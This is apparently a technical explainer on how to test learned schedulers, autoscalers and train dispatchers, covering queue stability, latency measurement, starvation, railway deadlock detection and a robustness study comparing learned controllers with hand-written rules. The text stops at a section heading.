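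A designer can guarantee stability by limiting when a learned scheduler is used. *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses the learned policy while the total number of jobs is at or below a threshold. Above the threshold, it switches to an older rule called back-pressure, under which each server works on the queue with the most jobs relative to the queue those jobs will join next, adjusted for how fast the server can serve them. Wang and colleagues prove that the combination is stable at every load below capacity. The only condition on the learned policy is that at least one server works whenever jobs are waiting.

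The guarantee rules out unlimited growth but allows a long queue. Suppose 95 jobs arrive every second, the threshold is 9,500 jobs, and the learned policy would be unstable on its own. The queue fills to around the threshold and stays there. By Little's law, the mean time in the system is the mean number of jobs divided by the arrival rate, or about 100 seconds. *Finite-Time Minimax Bounds and an Optimal Lyapunov Policy in Queueing Control* (2025) analyses total queue length directly, instead of only the gap between a scheduler and an ideal one that knows the system. An acceptance test should measure total queue length too, because customers experience the whole delay.

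Wang and colleagues ran each final policy 400 times in simulations of four networks. In a network of three queues and two servers, the better of their two training methods kept an average of 15.2 jobs in the system, compared with 17.0 for the better of two conventional rules. In a network of 27 queues, the figures were 69.3 and 71.3. In a two-queue network, a conventional rule did better, but by less than the margin of error.

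The experiments tested the policy without its guard (the threshold and the switch to back-pressure) because the pre-trained policies looked stable. They also used only one load per network, 90% of capacity in three of the four. The simulations are therefore evidence of shorter queues for the unguarded policy at those loads, while the proof covers the guarded version. A sweep of loads up to 98% of capacity with the guard in place would test the version that an operator would deploy.

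### Percentile targets and hard bounds

A percentile latency target, such as 99% of requests within 200 milliseconds, allows some requests to be late, so testers can check it by counting the late ones in a large enough sample. Mean latency can't replace this count because it can be low even when too many requests are late.

A hard latency bound permits no exceptions. If a machine tool will damage the part it is cutting when a command takes longer than 100 milliseconds to arrive, a million on-time commands show only that late ones are rare under the tested conditions. Engineers establish such a bound by worst-case timing analysis, which finds the longest time each piece of code can take on the actual processor, the longest time other work can block it, and the largest number of jobs that can arrive together.

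Suppose at most ten jobs can arrive in any 100 milliseconds and each takes at most 8 milliseconds to run. If all ten arrive at once, the last finishes within 80 milliseconds, before any more can arrive, so latency is at most 80 milliseconds. If a scheduler on the same processor needs up to 1 millisecond per job, this bound rises to 90 milliseconds. If the scheduler needs up to 3 milliseconds per job, ten jobs can take 110 milliseconds, and the next ten may arrive before they finish. The backlog, and therefore latency, can then grow without limit.

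A hard bound on delay requires a limit on arrivals. In the single-server model, any number of jobs may arrive in a short time, so delay has no upper limit, although long delays can be rare. At 80 jobs a second with a capacity of 100, only about two jobs in a billion take more than a second. An operator who wants a hard bound for a public service has to turn some requests away.

### Why a million delays may be too few

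Successive delays in one queue are strongly correlated because a backlog that delays one job also delays those behind it. If 100 of 10,000 requests are late and all 100 were waiting during the same one-second stall, the test recorded only one stall and provides little evidence about how often stalls happen.

The closer a controller runs to saturation, the longer its delay test needs to be. In the single-server model with a capacity of 100 jobs a second and 80 arrivals a second, about 80 successive delays give as much information about the mean as one independent delay. At 95 arrivals a second, it takes about 1,500 delays, and if capacity is also reduced to 96, it takes about 36,000. Measuring the mean to within 10% would take about seven minutes of data in the first case, nearly two hours in the second and about 40 hours in the third.

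Treating every request as independent makes the confidence interval far too narrow. Testers can instead make many separate runs, calculate the share of late requests in each, and treat each share as one observation. Each run must be long enough for the queue to settle. If testers have only one long recording, they can analyse it in blocks, as Khilji and colleagues did, provided that each block is much longer than a typical backlog.

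### Load generators that wait for replies

A load generator is a program that sends artificial requests to a system under test. If it waits for each reply before sending the next request, it can miss most of a delay, an error called coordinated omission.

Suppose a load generator is set to send a request every 10 milliseconds for 100 seconds, and the server normally replies in 1 millisecond but stalls once for a full second. If the generator waits for each reply before sending the next request, it sends only one request during the stall and records a delay of about 1,000 milliseconds. Its results contain nearly 10,000 fast replies and one slow one, so the 99.9th percentile is 1 millisecond. Real users would have kept sending requests during the stall. About 100 requests would have been delayed, some by almost a second, and the true 99.9th percentile is about 900 milliseconds.

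Waiting for replies also makes an unstable system look stable. A generator with 50 connections, each of which waits for a reply before sending its next request, never has more than 50 requests outstanding. As the server slows down, the generator sends requests less often, so the queue cannot grow past 50 however poor the scheduler is.

Testers can avoid both errors by setting the sending times in advance and measuring each delay from the request's scheduled time. A load generator that waits for each response before sending the next request is correct only when the real clients also wait, as when each worker program in a fixed group asks for a new task after finishing its last one.

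### When one request needs many servers

Many services divide a single request among many servers and reply when all of them have finished. Engineers call this fan-out, and it turns rare delays into common ones. Dean and Barroso (2013), in *The Tail at Scale*, give the example of a server that usually responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more 1% of the time. If a request needs 100 such servers, the chance that at least one is slow is

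1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

so nearly two thirds of users wait at least a second. With 2,000 servers that are each slow once in 10,000 requests, almost one user request in five is slow.

"The Tail at Scale" reports latency measurements from a Google service. The 99th-percentile latency was 10 milliseconds for a single randomly chosen server, 70 milliseconds for the fastest 95% of the servers involved in a request, and 140 milliseconds for all of them. Waiting for the slowest 5% therefore accounted for half of the 140 milliseconds.

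When each user request depends on many servers, the pass limit for one server has to be much stricter than the promise to users. If each request needs 100 servers, keeping 99% of requests fast requires each server to be fast about 99.99% of the time. Testers need roughly 100 times as many independent observations to check a 99.99% target as a 99% target, so measuring complete user requests is usually easier.

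The calculation assumes that servers are slow independently of one another. If all 100 are slow during the same 1% of the time, only 1% of user requests are slow. Google sometimes makes servers do their background work simultaneously for this reason. A learned scheduler could instead spread maintenance evenly through the day. Each server's delays may then look the same as before, while far more users wait on a slow server.

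Some services send a second copy of a request to another server when the first is slow. In one Google benchmark, this reduced the 99.9th percentile latency from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds and added only 2% more requests. Testers should leave such measures on, because they will affect what users experience. They should also record how often the candidate controller triggers them, because every extra copy uses capacity.

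### The time the candidate takes to decide

A neural network usually takes longer to decide than a hand-written rule, and this time can cancel out the benefit of a better choice. If a server takes 10 milliseconds to process each job and also runs the scheduler, a decision time of 0.42 milliseconds per job reduces its capacity from 100 to 96 jobs a second. That is the same 4% loss that raised the mean delay from 200 to 1,000 milliseconds at 95 jobs a second.

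Running the scheduler on a separate machine avoids taking computing time from the jobs, but the scheduler's own speed then limits how many jobs it can place. If it makes one decision at a time and each takes 20 milliseconds, it can place at most 50 jobs a second, however many servers are idle. A train dispatcher that acts every 20 seconds could take a full second to make each decision.

Venus, the learned Linux scheduler, takes an average of 50 microseconds to make a decision when it uses its neural network. It skips the network when a task's behaviour has changed little since the last decision, which avoids 12% to 98% of the calls, depending on the workload. The total overhead averaged 0.8% of processor time and reached 2.4% in the most demanding benchmark.

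These averages can be used to estimate the loss of capacity, but they don't provide a hard bound on decision time. The network does the same few thousand multiplications every time, yet its average decision time ranged from 37 to 60 microseconds across benchmarks. Mao, Ujcich and Ma attribute the fastest result to the network's weights staying in the processor's fast memory. The slowest decisions probably took longer than any of these averages.

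Testers should measure decision time inside the complete system, with the longest queue and the most machines the operator expects. They should report high percentiles as well as the mean.

### Starvation

Starvation occurs when a job waits indefinitely because the scheduler keeps choosing others. It can happen even when overall throughput and mean latency look normal. Suppose a server that can process 100 jobs a second receives 90 requests and 5 reports a second, with the same average processing time for both. If it serves them in order of arrival, each spends an average of 200 milliseconds in the system. If the scheduler always puts requests first, requests average 100 milliseconds and reports average two seconds, but the overall mean is still 200 milliseconds and throughput is unchanged.

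If small requests rise to 100 a second, they use the whole server and no report ever finishes, while throughput is at its maximum. The total queue grows by at least five jobs a second, which a load sweep would detect. But if the neglected class consists of one large job a day, the queue grows far too slowly to notice.

The test therefore needs separate figures for each class of job, including throughput, high latency percentiles and the slope of its queue. It should also record the age of the oldest waiting job, which might have a pass limit of one hour. Testers can also check the log for a fairness condition like the one Dai and colleagues use in their stability proof. Whenever a request receives a token of its answer, every unfinished request that arrived at least K places earlier must also make progress in that batch. K can be any fixed number, such as 100.

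Deadline figures, like average completion times, can leave out unfinished jobs. In *REACH*, Yu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a scheduler for networks of privately owned graphics processors, whose owners may switch them off at any moment. They tested it in simulation against three simple rules, including one that always picks the most powerful processors. At the heaviest load, 1,000 tasks, REACH completed 57.7% of tasks and met the deadline for 95.1%of those it completed. About 55% of all submitted tasks therefore finished on time.

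The difference grew when processors dropped out 16 times as often. REACH then completed around 40% of tasks, while its deadline figure remained above 95%. At least half of the submitted tasks failed or finished late, although Yu and colleagues treat the stable deadline figure as proof that REACH can guarantee quality of service. REACH still completed more tasks than any of the simple rules. It also completed 63.6% of the tasks marked as critical, compared with 30.3% for the rule that picks the most powerful processors. If the 63.6% and the overall 57.7% come from the same load, less urgent tasks must have had a completion rate below 57.7%, so a test should report results for every class.

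Venus shows a similar contrast between averages and individual programs. With Venus, the average run time across the main benchmarks was 3.4% shorter than with the default Linux scheduler. But exchanges in which two programs wait for each other's replies took about 20 times as long with one of the logging programs, though still less than 0.3 milliseconds. When a busy web server ran in the background, the database program Redis received 98% less processor share, which Mao, Ujcich and Ma derived from its run time.

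They also prove that a task in the lowest of the throttled queues can take at most N × w_max/w_min times as long as it would if all tasks took equal turns, where N is the number of queues and w_max and w_min are the longest and shortest minimum waits. In deliberately unfavourable tests, tasks took up to about 17 times as long, while the bound allowed between 10,000 and a million times. The bound rules out an endless wait but is much too loose to serve as a pass limit, since even a ratio of 10,000 would let a one-second task take nearly three hours.

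The proof also covers only the three throttled queues. It gives no assurance about the fourth, which holds the ordinary tasks that make up most of the computer's everyday work and gets a turn when none of the others is due. The proof assumes a single processor core and turns that last longer than any of the minimum waits. Under those assumptions, a throttled queue that always has work is due again as soon as its turn ends, so the ordinary queue would apparently never run. This is much less likely on the eight cores used in the tests, and Linux can return to its default scheduler if a task starves.

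## How are deadlocks tested?

Testers look for deadlocks by checking, throughout a run, whether some group of trains, jobs or vehicles can never move again. The classic example is a single-track railway with a passing loop, a short second track where one train can wait while another goes by. Two eastbound trains stand side by side, one on the main track and one in the loop, and a westbound train has stopped facing them on the single track to the east. None of them can move, because the eastbound trains need the track that the westbound train occupies, and the westbound train needs one of theirs.

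Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, writing about computer operating systems in 1971, listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. On this railway they are:

1. Mutual exclusion: each piece of track holds only one train at a time.
2. Hold and wait: each train keeps its track while it waits for the next one.
3. No preemption: nobody can take a track away from a train, because trains can't reverse.
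4. Circular wait: the westbound train waits for an eastbound train, which waits for the westbound train.

Breaking any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. A data-centre scheduler can often break the third. If two jobs each need eight graphics processors and each holds four of the last eight, the scheduler can stop one job and give its processors to the other, although the stopped job may lose some work. A railway would have to back up a train. *Linear-Time Optimal Deadlock Detection for Efficient Scheduling in Multi-Track Railway Networks* (Doshi, Tripathi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as expensive and a cause of large delays. A train dispatcher therefore mainly has to avoid the fourth condition.

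### Deadlock, livelock and delay

In a livelock, the agents keep moving but get no closer to finishing. Two warehouse robots that meet in an aisle may both step left, then both step right, and repeat this forever. A long delay differs from both a deadlock and a livelock because it ends on its own. A train stuck behind a broken-down train will move once the repair is finished.

A simple timeout cannot reliably distinguish deadlocks, livelocks and ordinary breakdowns. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and Laurent, 2020) introduced Flatland, a simplified railway simulation built with Swiss Federal Railways, in which trains move across a grid of track cells. In its 2020 competition, breakdowns lasted 20 to 50 time steps. A detector that reported a deadlock whenever a train stood still for 30 steps would mislabel many ordinary breakdowns and miss every livelock.

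Testers can detect livelock by adding up the distance all trains still have to travel. If trains keep moving but this total doesn't reach a new low for longer than any sensible detour would take, they are probably livelocked. Where routes are fixed and trains can't reverse, every move shortens the total, so livelock is impossible. It becomes possible when the dispatcher can reroute trains. In the 2020 competition, every piece of track belonged to a loop, so a train could circle until the run ended.

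Learned dispatchers can deadlock or run out of time. *Freight train scheduling via decentralised multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (Bretas, Mendes and colleagues, 2021) trained a dispatcher on a model of an Australian coal railway. In one test case, the dispatcher seems to have caused deadlocks early in training, later reached the step limit with trips unfinished, and eventually got every train to complete its trip. A test that records only "unfinished" would not distinguish the two failures, which engineers would need to fix differently.

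### Finding the trains that cannot move

To find a deadlock, testers draw an arrow from each waiting train to the train that occupies the track it needs. If every train has only one possible next track, a cycle of arrows means a deadlock.

When trains can choose between tracks, a cycle may be harmless. In the opening example, if the train in the loop were heading west and had a clear way out, the westbound train outside and the eastbound train on the main track would still be waiting for each other. But once the loop was empty, the train outside could enter it and the eastbound train could leave.

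A short procedure handles both cases:

1. Mark every train whose next track is free, including broken-down trains that will be repaired.
2. Mark every train that could use a track now occupied by a marked train.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no more trains.
4. Report the unmarked trains as deadlocked.

The number of deadlocked trains depends on whether the definition includes trains queued behind a deadlock with no other way out. If two trains face each other and six are stuck behind them, the cycle contains two trains but the deadlock strands eight. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at Swiss Federal Railways, would count all eight because it defines a train as deadlocked if it can't move for the rest of the run. Two test reports on the same deadlock could therefore differ by a factor of four.

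### Deadlocks that are certain before they are visible

The procedure finds trains that are already stuck, but a deadlock can be certain well before that. Take a single-track line with no passing loop, divided into five sections that each take three minutes to cross. One train enters the first section from the west just as another enters the fifth from the east. The three sections between them are free, so neither train is waiting and the graph has no arrows. Nine minutes later, both have stopped face to face. A dispatcher that acts every 20 seconds would make 27 more decisions in that time, and none of them could prevent the deadlock. (Signalling on many real lines would refuse entry to the second train, but Flatland allows it in.)

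Doshi and colleagues call a state safe if some sequence of moves brings every train to its destination, and unsafe otherwise. In their model, an unsafe state always leads to deadlock. Each move shortens the total remaining journey by one step, so the trains must eventually stop, and since they can't all arrive, some journeys are left unfinished.

Checking whether a state is safe is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large network. But Doshi and colleagues show that the check is easy if every station and every section between stations has at least two tracks. An unsafe state then always contains a group of full stations or sections whose trains all need to move to another station or section in the group. These trains are already stuck, even if traffic elsewhere looks normal, so the marking procedure finds them.

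On single-track lines, testers can save every state of a run and, after a deadlock, work backwards to the last safe state. The decision made there is the mistake to investigate. A test run that ended five minutes after two trains entered the line would miss a deadlock that formed later.

### Which number to report

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. In this example, two dispatchers each control 100 eight-hour shifts of 50 trains:

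| | Dispatcher A | Dispatcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlocks | 4 | 1 |
| Deadlocks per 1,000 operating hours | 5 | 1.25 |
| Trains stranded per deadlock | 2 | 40 |
| Share of all trains stranded | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| Time to clear each deadlock | 30 minutes | 6 hours |

B has fewer deadlocks, but A strands fewer trains and blocks the line for two hours in total, compared with six for B. An operator whose staff have to travel to clear each deadlock may prefer B, while passengers would probably prefer A. Reporting deadlocks per hour makes runs of different lengths comparable, and reporting them per train accounts for differences in traffic. If both frequency and severity matter, the operator can set a pass limit for each.

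The share of trains in deadlock also doesn't show how often deadlocks happen. In the hardest test by Castagna and colleagues, with 80 trains, the learned dispatcher left an average of at most four trains per run in deadlock, or 5%. An average of four could mean four trains in every run or 40 trains in one run out of ten. The sample size is also only 50 runs, rather than 4,000 trains, because trains in the same run are not independent.

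Testers can't measure recovery time in Flatland because its trains never reverse, so a deadlock lasts until the run ends. They need a simulation in which staff can back trains up and doing so takes a realistic amount of time.

### Why a deadlock limit needs a throughput limit

A test that counted only deadlocks would give a perfect result to a dispatcher that lets only one train at a time onto a line. This rule prevents deadlocks but wastes capacity. If the journey takes an hour, the dispatcher moves eight trains in an eight-hour shift. If the line were divided into ten sections that each take six minutes to cross, trains travelling in the same direction could leave every six minutes or so, and the line could carry nearly ten times as many.

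Learned dispatchers can also learn to avoid deadlocks by keeping trains at their starting stations. In *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first trained a Flatland dispatcher with a penalty for deadlocks and no reward for departures. In runs with 50 trains, 21% of trains never left their starting station. When they added a reward for departures, almost all trains departed and the share that arrived rose from 70% to 86%. But the share that departed without arriving also rose, from 9% to 13%. These last two figures aren't deadlock rates, because some of those trains may still have been travelling when the run ended.

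Testers should measure deadlocks and throughput in the same runs, using as many trains as the operator needs to move. A train that never departs should count against throughput.

### Why completion rates and Flatland scores are not deadlock rates

A train can miss its destination because it deadlocked, ran late or never left. When the dispatcher of Castagna and colleagues controlled 80 trains, about half reached their destinations, although at most 5% were deadlocked. Many of the others never departed because the dispatcher had delayed them until too little time was left for the journey. Digitale Schiene Deutschland reports a 94% success rate for its learned dispatcher, but this figure also doesn't show how many of the other 6% were deadlocks.

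Flatland competitions combine all of this into a normalised return, which is 1 for a perfect run and 0 for the worst possible one:

score = 1 − total penalty/(time steps × trains)

The Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics* uses a penalty score as the primary measure for the 2026 challenge at ECML PKDD, a machine-learning conference. A train loses one point for each step it is late at its destination, at least 100 points if it never arrives, 50 for each stop it misses and 250 for a collision. Deadlock has no separate penalty. The total penalty for one train can't exceed the number of steps in the run.

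In a run of 1,000 steps with 50 trains, a deadlock that strands two trains lowers the score by at most 0.04, which is also how much the score would fall if all 50 trains arrived 40 steps late. Evaluation continues as long as at least 25% of the trains in each group of five scenarios finish, so an entry can leave most trains stranded and still go on to the next group.

A dispatcher can score highly even when most trains fail to arrive. In one of the largest tests by Jiang and colleagues, with 400 trains, only 34.9% arrived but the normalised return was 0.704. That version of Flatland penalised an unfinished train for its lateness and its remaining distance, and the trains that didn't arrive received, on average, no more than about 45% of the maximum penalty. A dispatcher can also outscore one that gets more trains to their destinations. Over all the tests, the learned dispatcher scored 125.3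 with 66.4% of trains arriving, while a planning-based competitor scored 118.0 with 76.9%.

These scores suit a competition about punctual traffic, but an operator can't check them against a limit on deadlocks.

### How learned dispatchers have done in Flatland

The 2020 competition is old by now, but it compared planning and learning on the same hidden networks. Laurent, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Flatland Competition 2020*, describe four of the entries:

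| Entry | Method | Score | Trains that arrived | Networks attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Planning | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | Learned | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 |
| Netcetera | Learned | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Learned | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 |

Each entry's score was summed over all the networks it could attempt in eight hours, which is how JBR_HSE beat Netcetera with a lower share of arrivals. The networks also became harder as the test went on, so the two percentages are for different sets of problems.

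The planning entry first computed a path for each train that avoided the paths already computed for other trains. After a breakdown, it made trains use each piece of track in the same order as in the original plan. Since every train could finish in the original plan, this order contains no circular wait, and every train arrives eventually. This rule made some trains wait unnecessarily, so the team added a step that replanned the affected trains.

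The learned entries had no such guarantee. All three penalised deadlocks in training and limited how many trains were on the map. JBR_HSE trained a second model to estimate each train's chance of arriving, and at first allowed a departure only if that chance exceeded 92%. MARMot-Lab-NUS put hand-coded traffic lights around groups of switches so that only one train could be inside at a time. Netcetera's team considered its own dispatcher too cautious for large networks.

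Castagna and colleagues trained one policy to decide when each train departs and another to route it, then ran 50 tests at each of five traffic levels. They report that at the higher levels, more trains arrived with the two learned policies than with any of four comparators, including the planning method from An_Old_Driver and the earlier learned dispatcher from Jiang and colleagues. Replacing either learned policy with a simple rule gave worse results in dense traffic.

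This comparison doesn't settle whether learning or planning is better. Castagna and colleagues gave all trains the same speed, and the number on the network at once peaked at about 64 of 80. With the mixed speeds the older methods were designed for, the peak was about 46. They also report deadlocks for the planning method, although the original entry's rule for breakdowns should prevent them. They may have run the method without that rule, since they describe only its initial path planning.

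### Deadlocks on a coal railway

Bretas and colleagues studied a coal railway in Australia's Hunter Valley that serves about 30 mines up to 420 kilometres from the port. Many of the mines are on single-track lines with passing loops. In the 2021 study, trains spent 17% to 72% less time waiting under the learned dispatcher than under the simulator's first-come-first-served rule, across ten test cases with 20 runs each.

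In *Addressing deadlock in large‐scale, complex rail networks via multi‐agent deep reinforcement learning*, Bretas, Mendes and colleagues (2025) report that the basic learned dispatcher beat the simple rule in cases with up to 60 trains but failed in more complex ones. Testing only the easier cases would therefore have made it look ready. A version trained specifically to deal with deadlocks found a way for every train to finish in every case tested, and it beat the simple rule in 94% of them.

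### Excluding deadlocks by construction

Engineers can forbid every move that leads to an unsafe state, so that a learned dispatcher chooses only among the remaining moves. If the model of the railway is correct, this prevents deadlocks in every possible run. Measuring the deadlock rate gives weaker evidence, since 2,995 shifts without a deadlock would support only the claim that deadlocks occur in fewer than 0.1% of shifts.

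The simplest rules of this kind waste capacity. One is to reserve a train's whole path before it departs. This breaks the hold-and-wait condition but can limit a single-track line to one train at a time. A less wasteful rule lets a train move only if it will stop at a place with at least one other free track. This prevents deadlocks but forbids many harmless moves.

Doshi and colleagues compared that cautious rule with an exact one that forbids only unsafe moves. They also included a greedy rule that allows a train to move if it has at least two possible moves ahead, which doesn't guarantee safety. They used timetables from three parts of the Indian railway network and eight artificial ones. The exact rule works on a graph of stations and track sections, with an arrow from each train's current place to its next one. A state is safe if every full place has a path along the arrows to a place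 with a free track. Some of the average delays, in minutes, were:

| Network | Cautious rule | Greedy rule | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajmer | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Kanpur | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Konkan | 60.3 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| Artificial, 6 trains | 12.1 | deadlock | 6.4 |
| Artificial, 500 trains | 1,488 | deadlock | 1,228 |

On the Konkan line, the cautious rule added nearly 18 minutes to the average delay, while the greedy rule was about as fast as the exact one. But the greedy rule deadlocked in three of the 11 networks. Testing it only on three real timetables where it did not deadlock would have made it look safer than it is.

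The exact rule is fast enough for a dispatcher to check every possible move before choosing one, since its running time grows only in proportion to the number of trains. But the guarantee requires at least two tracks everywhere. Doshi and colleagues let a train enter a single-track section only if it can continue to a place with several tracks before any other train moves. This is safe but can make other trains wait. They leave open whether using the rule while training a learned dispatcher would also help.

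Forbidding unsafe moves is harder when each vehicle decides for itself. For example, two trains at opposite ends of a single track can each enter or wait, and they deadlock only if both enter. If each train may only make moves that are safe whatever the other does, neither may enter, so the rule against deadlock stops all traffic. A central controller could avoid this by sending one train first.

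Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a set of promises, one for each vehicle. If the second train promises to wait, the first may enter. Before training, an algorithm checks that the promises together guarantee safety and that the vehicles can keep them. It then lists the actions each vehicle may take in each situation. During training, another algorithm tries the approved sets of promises and favours the one that earns the most reward.

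One of the six test environments is a simulated warehouse with two robots. Its safety rule forbids an empty robot from staying in the way of a robot that carries a requested shelf. The rule does not cover every deadlock, but many warehouse deadlocks begin with a blocked robot. The promises could satisfy the rule, but separate permissions could not, because in some situations one robot had no action that was safe against everything the other might do.

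The method takes more work before deployment than the railway rule. In the largest test environments, the algorithm examined up to 12,001 sets of promises and approved at most 390. If none of the approved sets allows the best coordinated behaviour, the vehicles lose some performance. The proof also requires a finite model that includes every situation relevant to the safety rule, which is easier to build for two robots on a small grid than for a busy warehouse.

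Where engineers exclude deadlocks in this way, testers still need to check that the rule permits and forbids the right moves in states they know to be safe or unsafe. They also need runs in which the model's assumptions fail. For example, if a derailed wagon closes one track of a two-track station, a rule that still counts two tracks may let in the train that causes a deadlock.

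## Against which controller, and under which disturbances, should a candidate be tested?

Testers should compare a candidate with the controller it would replace, tuned as well as the operator can manage. They should choose the kinds and sizes of disturbances before the first run. Changing either the comparison controller or the disturbances can reverse the result. A learned autoscaler that easily beats a crude rule may lose to the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, and a scheduler that wins when its measurements arrive very late may lose when they arrive only slightly late.

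### Nine predictions about three systems

Operators often say they distrust learned controllers because such controllers cope badly with late measurements and unusual workloads. Khilji and colleagues at TU Wien tested this explanation on three influential systems published between 2016 and 2019. DeepRM packs jobs onto a cluster, Decima schedules jobs made up of dependent stages, and Rossi scales services. The team compared each system with the strongest hand-written rule in its released code: a packing rule called Tetris* for DeepRM, a rule that divides the machines into fixed shares for Decima, and a simple threshold rule for Rossi.

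They predicted that each of the three learned controllers would do worse than its comparator under each of three disturbances. Before any disturbed run, they recorded the comparator, the measure, the size of the disturbance and the statistical test in a timestamped document. Each of the nine tests used 30 pairs, and they corrected the results for multiple testing.

In the first disturbance, the controller acts on old measurements. Khilji and colleagues set the delay at 10 seconds, based on the 95th percentile of delays reported for Google's Borg. For Decima, they set the simulator's own delay setting to the top of its calibrated range.

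The second disturbance makes job lengths more uneven. Khilji and colleagues replaced the usual exponential distribution with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a job lasts longer than x is

(m/x)^1.5

where m is the shortest possible length. They took the exponent from records of a Google cluster. If both distributions have the same mean, one job in 164 lasts more than ten times the mean under the Pareto distribution, compared with one in 22,000 under the exponential. For Decima, they shifted the mix of jobs towards the heavier-tailed statistics of a production trace from Alibaba.

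The third disturbance alters the learned controller's inputs in the direction most likely to change its decision:

x′ = x + ε × sign(g)

where x is the input, g shows which way each number must move to make the chosen action less attractive, and ε is the size of the move. They set ε at 0.05, or 5% of the range for an input that runs from 0 to 1, because ordinary jitter in production measurements is about as large as the alterations used in research on attacks. Rossi reads its inputs in coarse bands, so the alteration moved a reading into a different band. Only the learned controller received altered inputs. In a real data centre, noise in a shared measurement would usually affect both controllers.

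### Why seven predictions failed

Seven of the nine predictions failed. In this table, a positive number means that the learned controller did better than its comparator:

| System and measure | Delayed measurements | Heavy-tailed workload | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, mean slowdown | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi, cost | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima, mean completion time | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

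The two successful predictions are weak evidence about the effect of disturbances, because Rossi was already behind the threshold rule without any. The failed predictions don't show that learned controllers are robust either. With delayed measurements, Tetris* did nothing in 68.6% of steps because of how the test harness handled outdated decisions. When the harness instead placed the first job that fitted, DeepRM's lead shrank by 63%, so most of that lead came from how the testers had implemented the delay.

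The test also measured which controller was ahead under the disturbance, rather than which lost more. DeepRM led by 24.5 without a disturbance and by 23.6 with altered inputs. It may have lost slightly more than Tetris*, which read the true values, but the prediction still counted as a failure because DeepRM stayed ahead. An operator can measure the disturbance's effect on the lead by subtracting the undisturbed difference from the disturbed one. The disturbed difference matters more for choosing a controller, since one that loses a lot may still be the better one.

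Altering DeepRM's inputs changed its preferred action in about 70% of the states examined but hardly affected its results. Khilji and colleagues suspected that this was because DeepRM usually had several almost equally good actions to choose from. However, when they retrained it with three visible actions instead of ten, the alterations did no more damage than before, so the reason remains unknown. The number of changed decisions is therefore a poor measure of their effect on the operation.

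### How a lead of 965 became 23

Khilji and colleagues replaced the threshold rule with their reconstruction of the Kubernetes autoscaler, keeping the learned controller, workload and delay the same. Rossi's lead under delay fell from 965 cost units to 23.

| Condition | Rossi's lead over the threshold rule | Rossi's lead over the Kubernetes-style autoscaler |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
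| 10-second delay | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavy-tailed workload | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Altered inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The threshold rule collapsed because it kept correcting a problem it had already solved. Suppose a service has enough work to keep 2.5 copies fully busy and has three copies running. Once a second, a rule adds a copy if utilisation is above 70% and removes one if it is below 40%. With current measurements, the rule adds one copy because utilisation is 83%, then stops because utilisation has fallen to 62.5%. If the measurements are ten seconds old, they still show 83% after the first copy is added, so the rule keeps adding copies until it reaches its limit of ten. Then the low readings arrive, and it removes copies until only one is left, with 2.5 times as much work as it can handle. In the experiment, the threshold rule swung between its limits in the same way, and the load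 repeatedly reached about three times what the running copies could handle.

With its 50% target, the Kubernetes-style autoscaler in this example would go from three copies to five in one step. It next checks 15 seconds later, when even a ten-second-old measurement reflects the change. It also ignores small deviations and waits 300 seconds before removing copies, so one outdated low reading doesn't make it scale down.

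Khilji and colleagues attribute the autoscaler's stability to the tolerance and the wait. But when they set the wait to zero, the autoscaler did better against Rossi under delay, and at the 50% target it went from losing by 23 units to winning. The wait therefore can't be the main reason it avoided the collapse. The size of its steps and the 15-second interval probably matter more.

The threshold rule also performs well when delays are short. In the three conditions without delay, its cost was about 54 units lower than that of the Kubernetes-style autoscaler. It remained competitive with delays of up to two seconds and fell far behind only at delays of five seconds or more. An operator with fast monitoring might reasonably prefer it.

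These figures can show how often a disturbance must occur before a candidate is worth deploying. Suppose measurements are either current or ten seconds late. Rossi has a lower average cost than the threshold rule if measurements are late more than about 8% of the time, because 965 × 0.08 roughly equals 86 × 0.92. To have a lower average cost than the Kubernetes-style autoscaler, it would need measurements to be late more than about 58% of the time. Rossi could therefore be a sensible precaution if the alternative is the threshold rule, but rarely if the alternative is the autoscaler.

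### What the study shows about Decima

Decima's designers reported that it beat tuned hand-written schedulers by 21% on a live cluster of 25 machines. Khilji and colleagues couldn't confirm this figure with the released code, and an operator couldn't either, because the code contains a simulator instead of the cluster software and leaves out Graphene, one of the strongest competing schedulers. When Khilji and colleagues trained Decima for the full 10,000 rounds, it beat the fixed-shares rule by 3.0%. This result doesn't refute the 21%, which came from a different comparison on different equipment.

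Decima's result under delay depended on the size of the delay. At the planned setting of 1.0, Decima was far ahead, but at 0.25 the fixed-shares rule finished jobs 13,305 units sooner on average and won 24 of the 30 pairs. Khilji and colleagues looked for a rounding error in the simulated delay and found none. They drew new random delays for each setting, so some of the variation between settings may come from the draws. Either way, testing only at 1.0 would have missed Decima's loss at 0.25.

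They also compared Decima with a scheduler that always favours the job with the least work remaining and accounts for dependencies between stages. They consider this scheduler a stronger comparator, and Decima beat it in all four conditions. But with altered inputs, which affected neither comparator, Decima led this scheduler by about 150,000 units and the fixed-shares rule by only 2,001. If both comparisons used the same runs and units, the supposedly stronger scheduler was much slower than the fixed-shares rule. The four wins count in Decima's favour, but less than they would against a strong scheduler.

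Khilji and colleagues conclude that the published comparisons can't settle whether learning improves these operations. Their study doesn't show that learned control fails, because all its results come from simulators that leave out factors such as contention between services, and two of the three systems come from overlapping groups of researchers.

### Choosing and tuning the comparator

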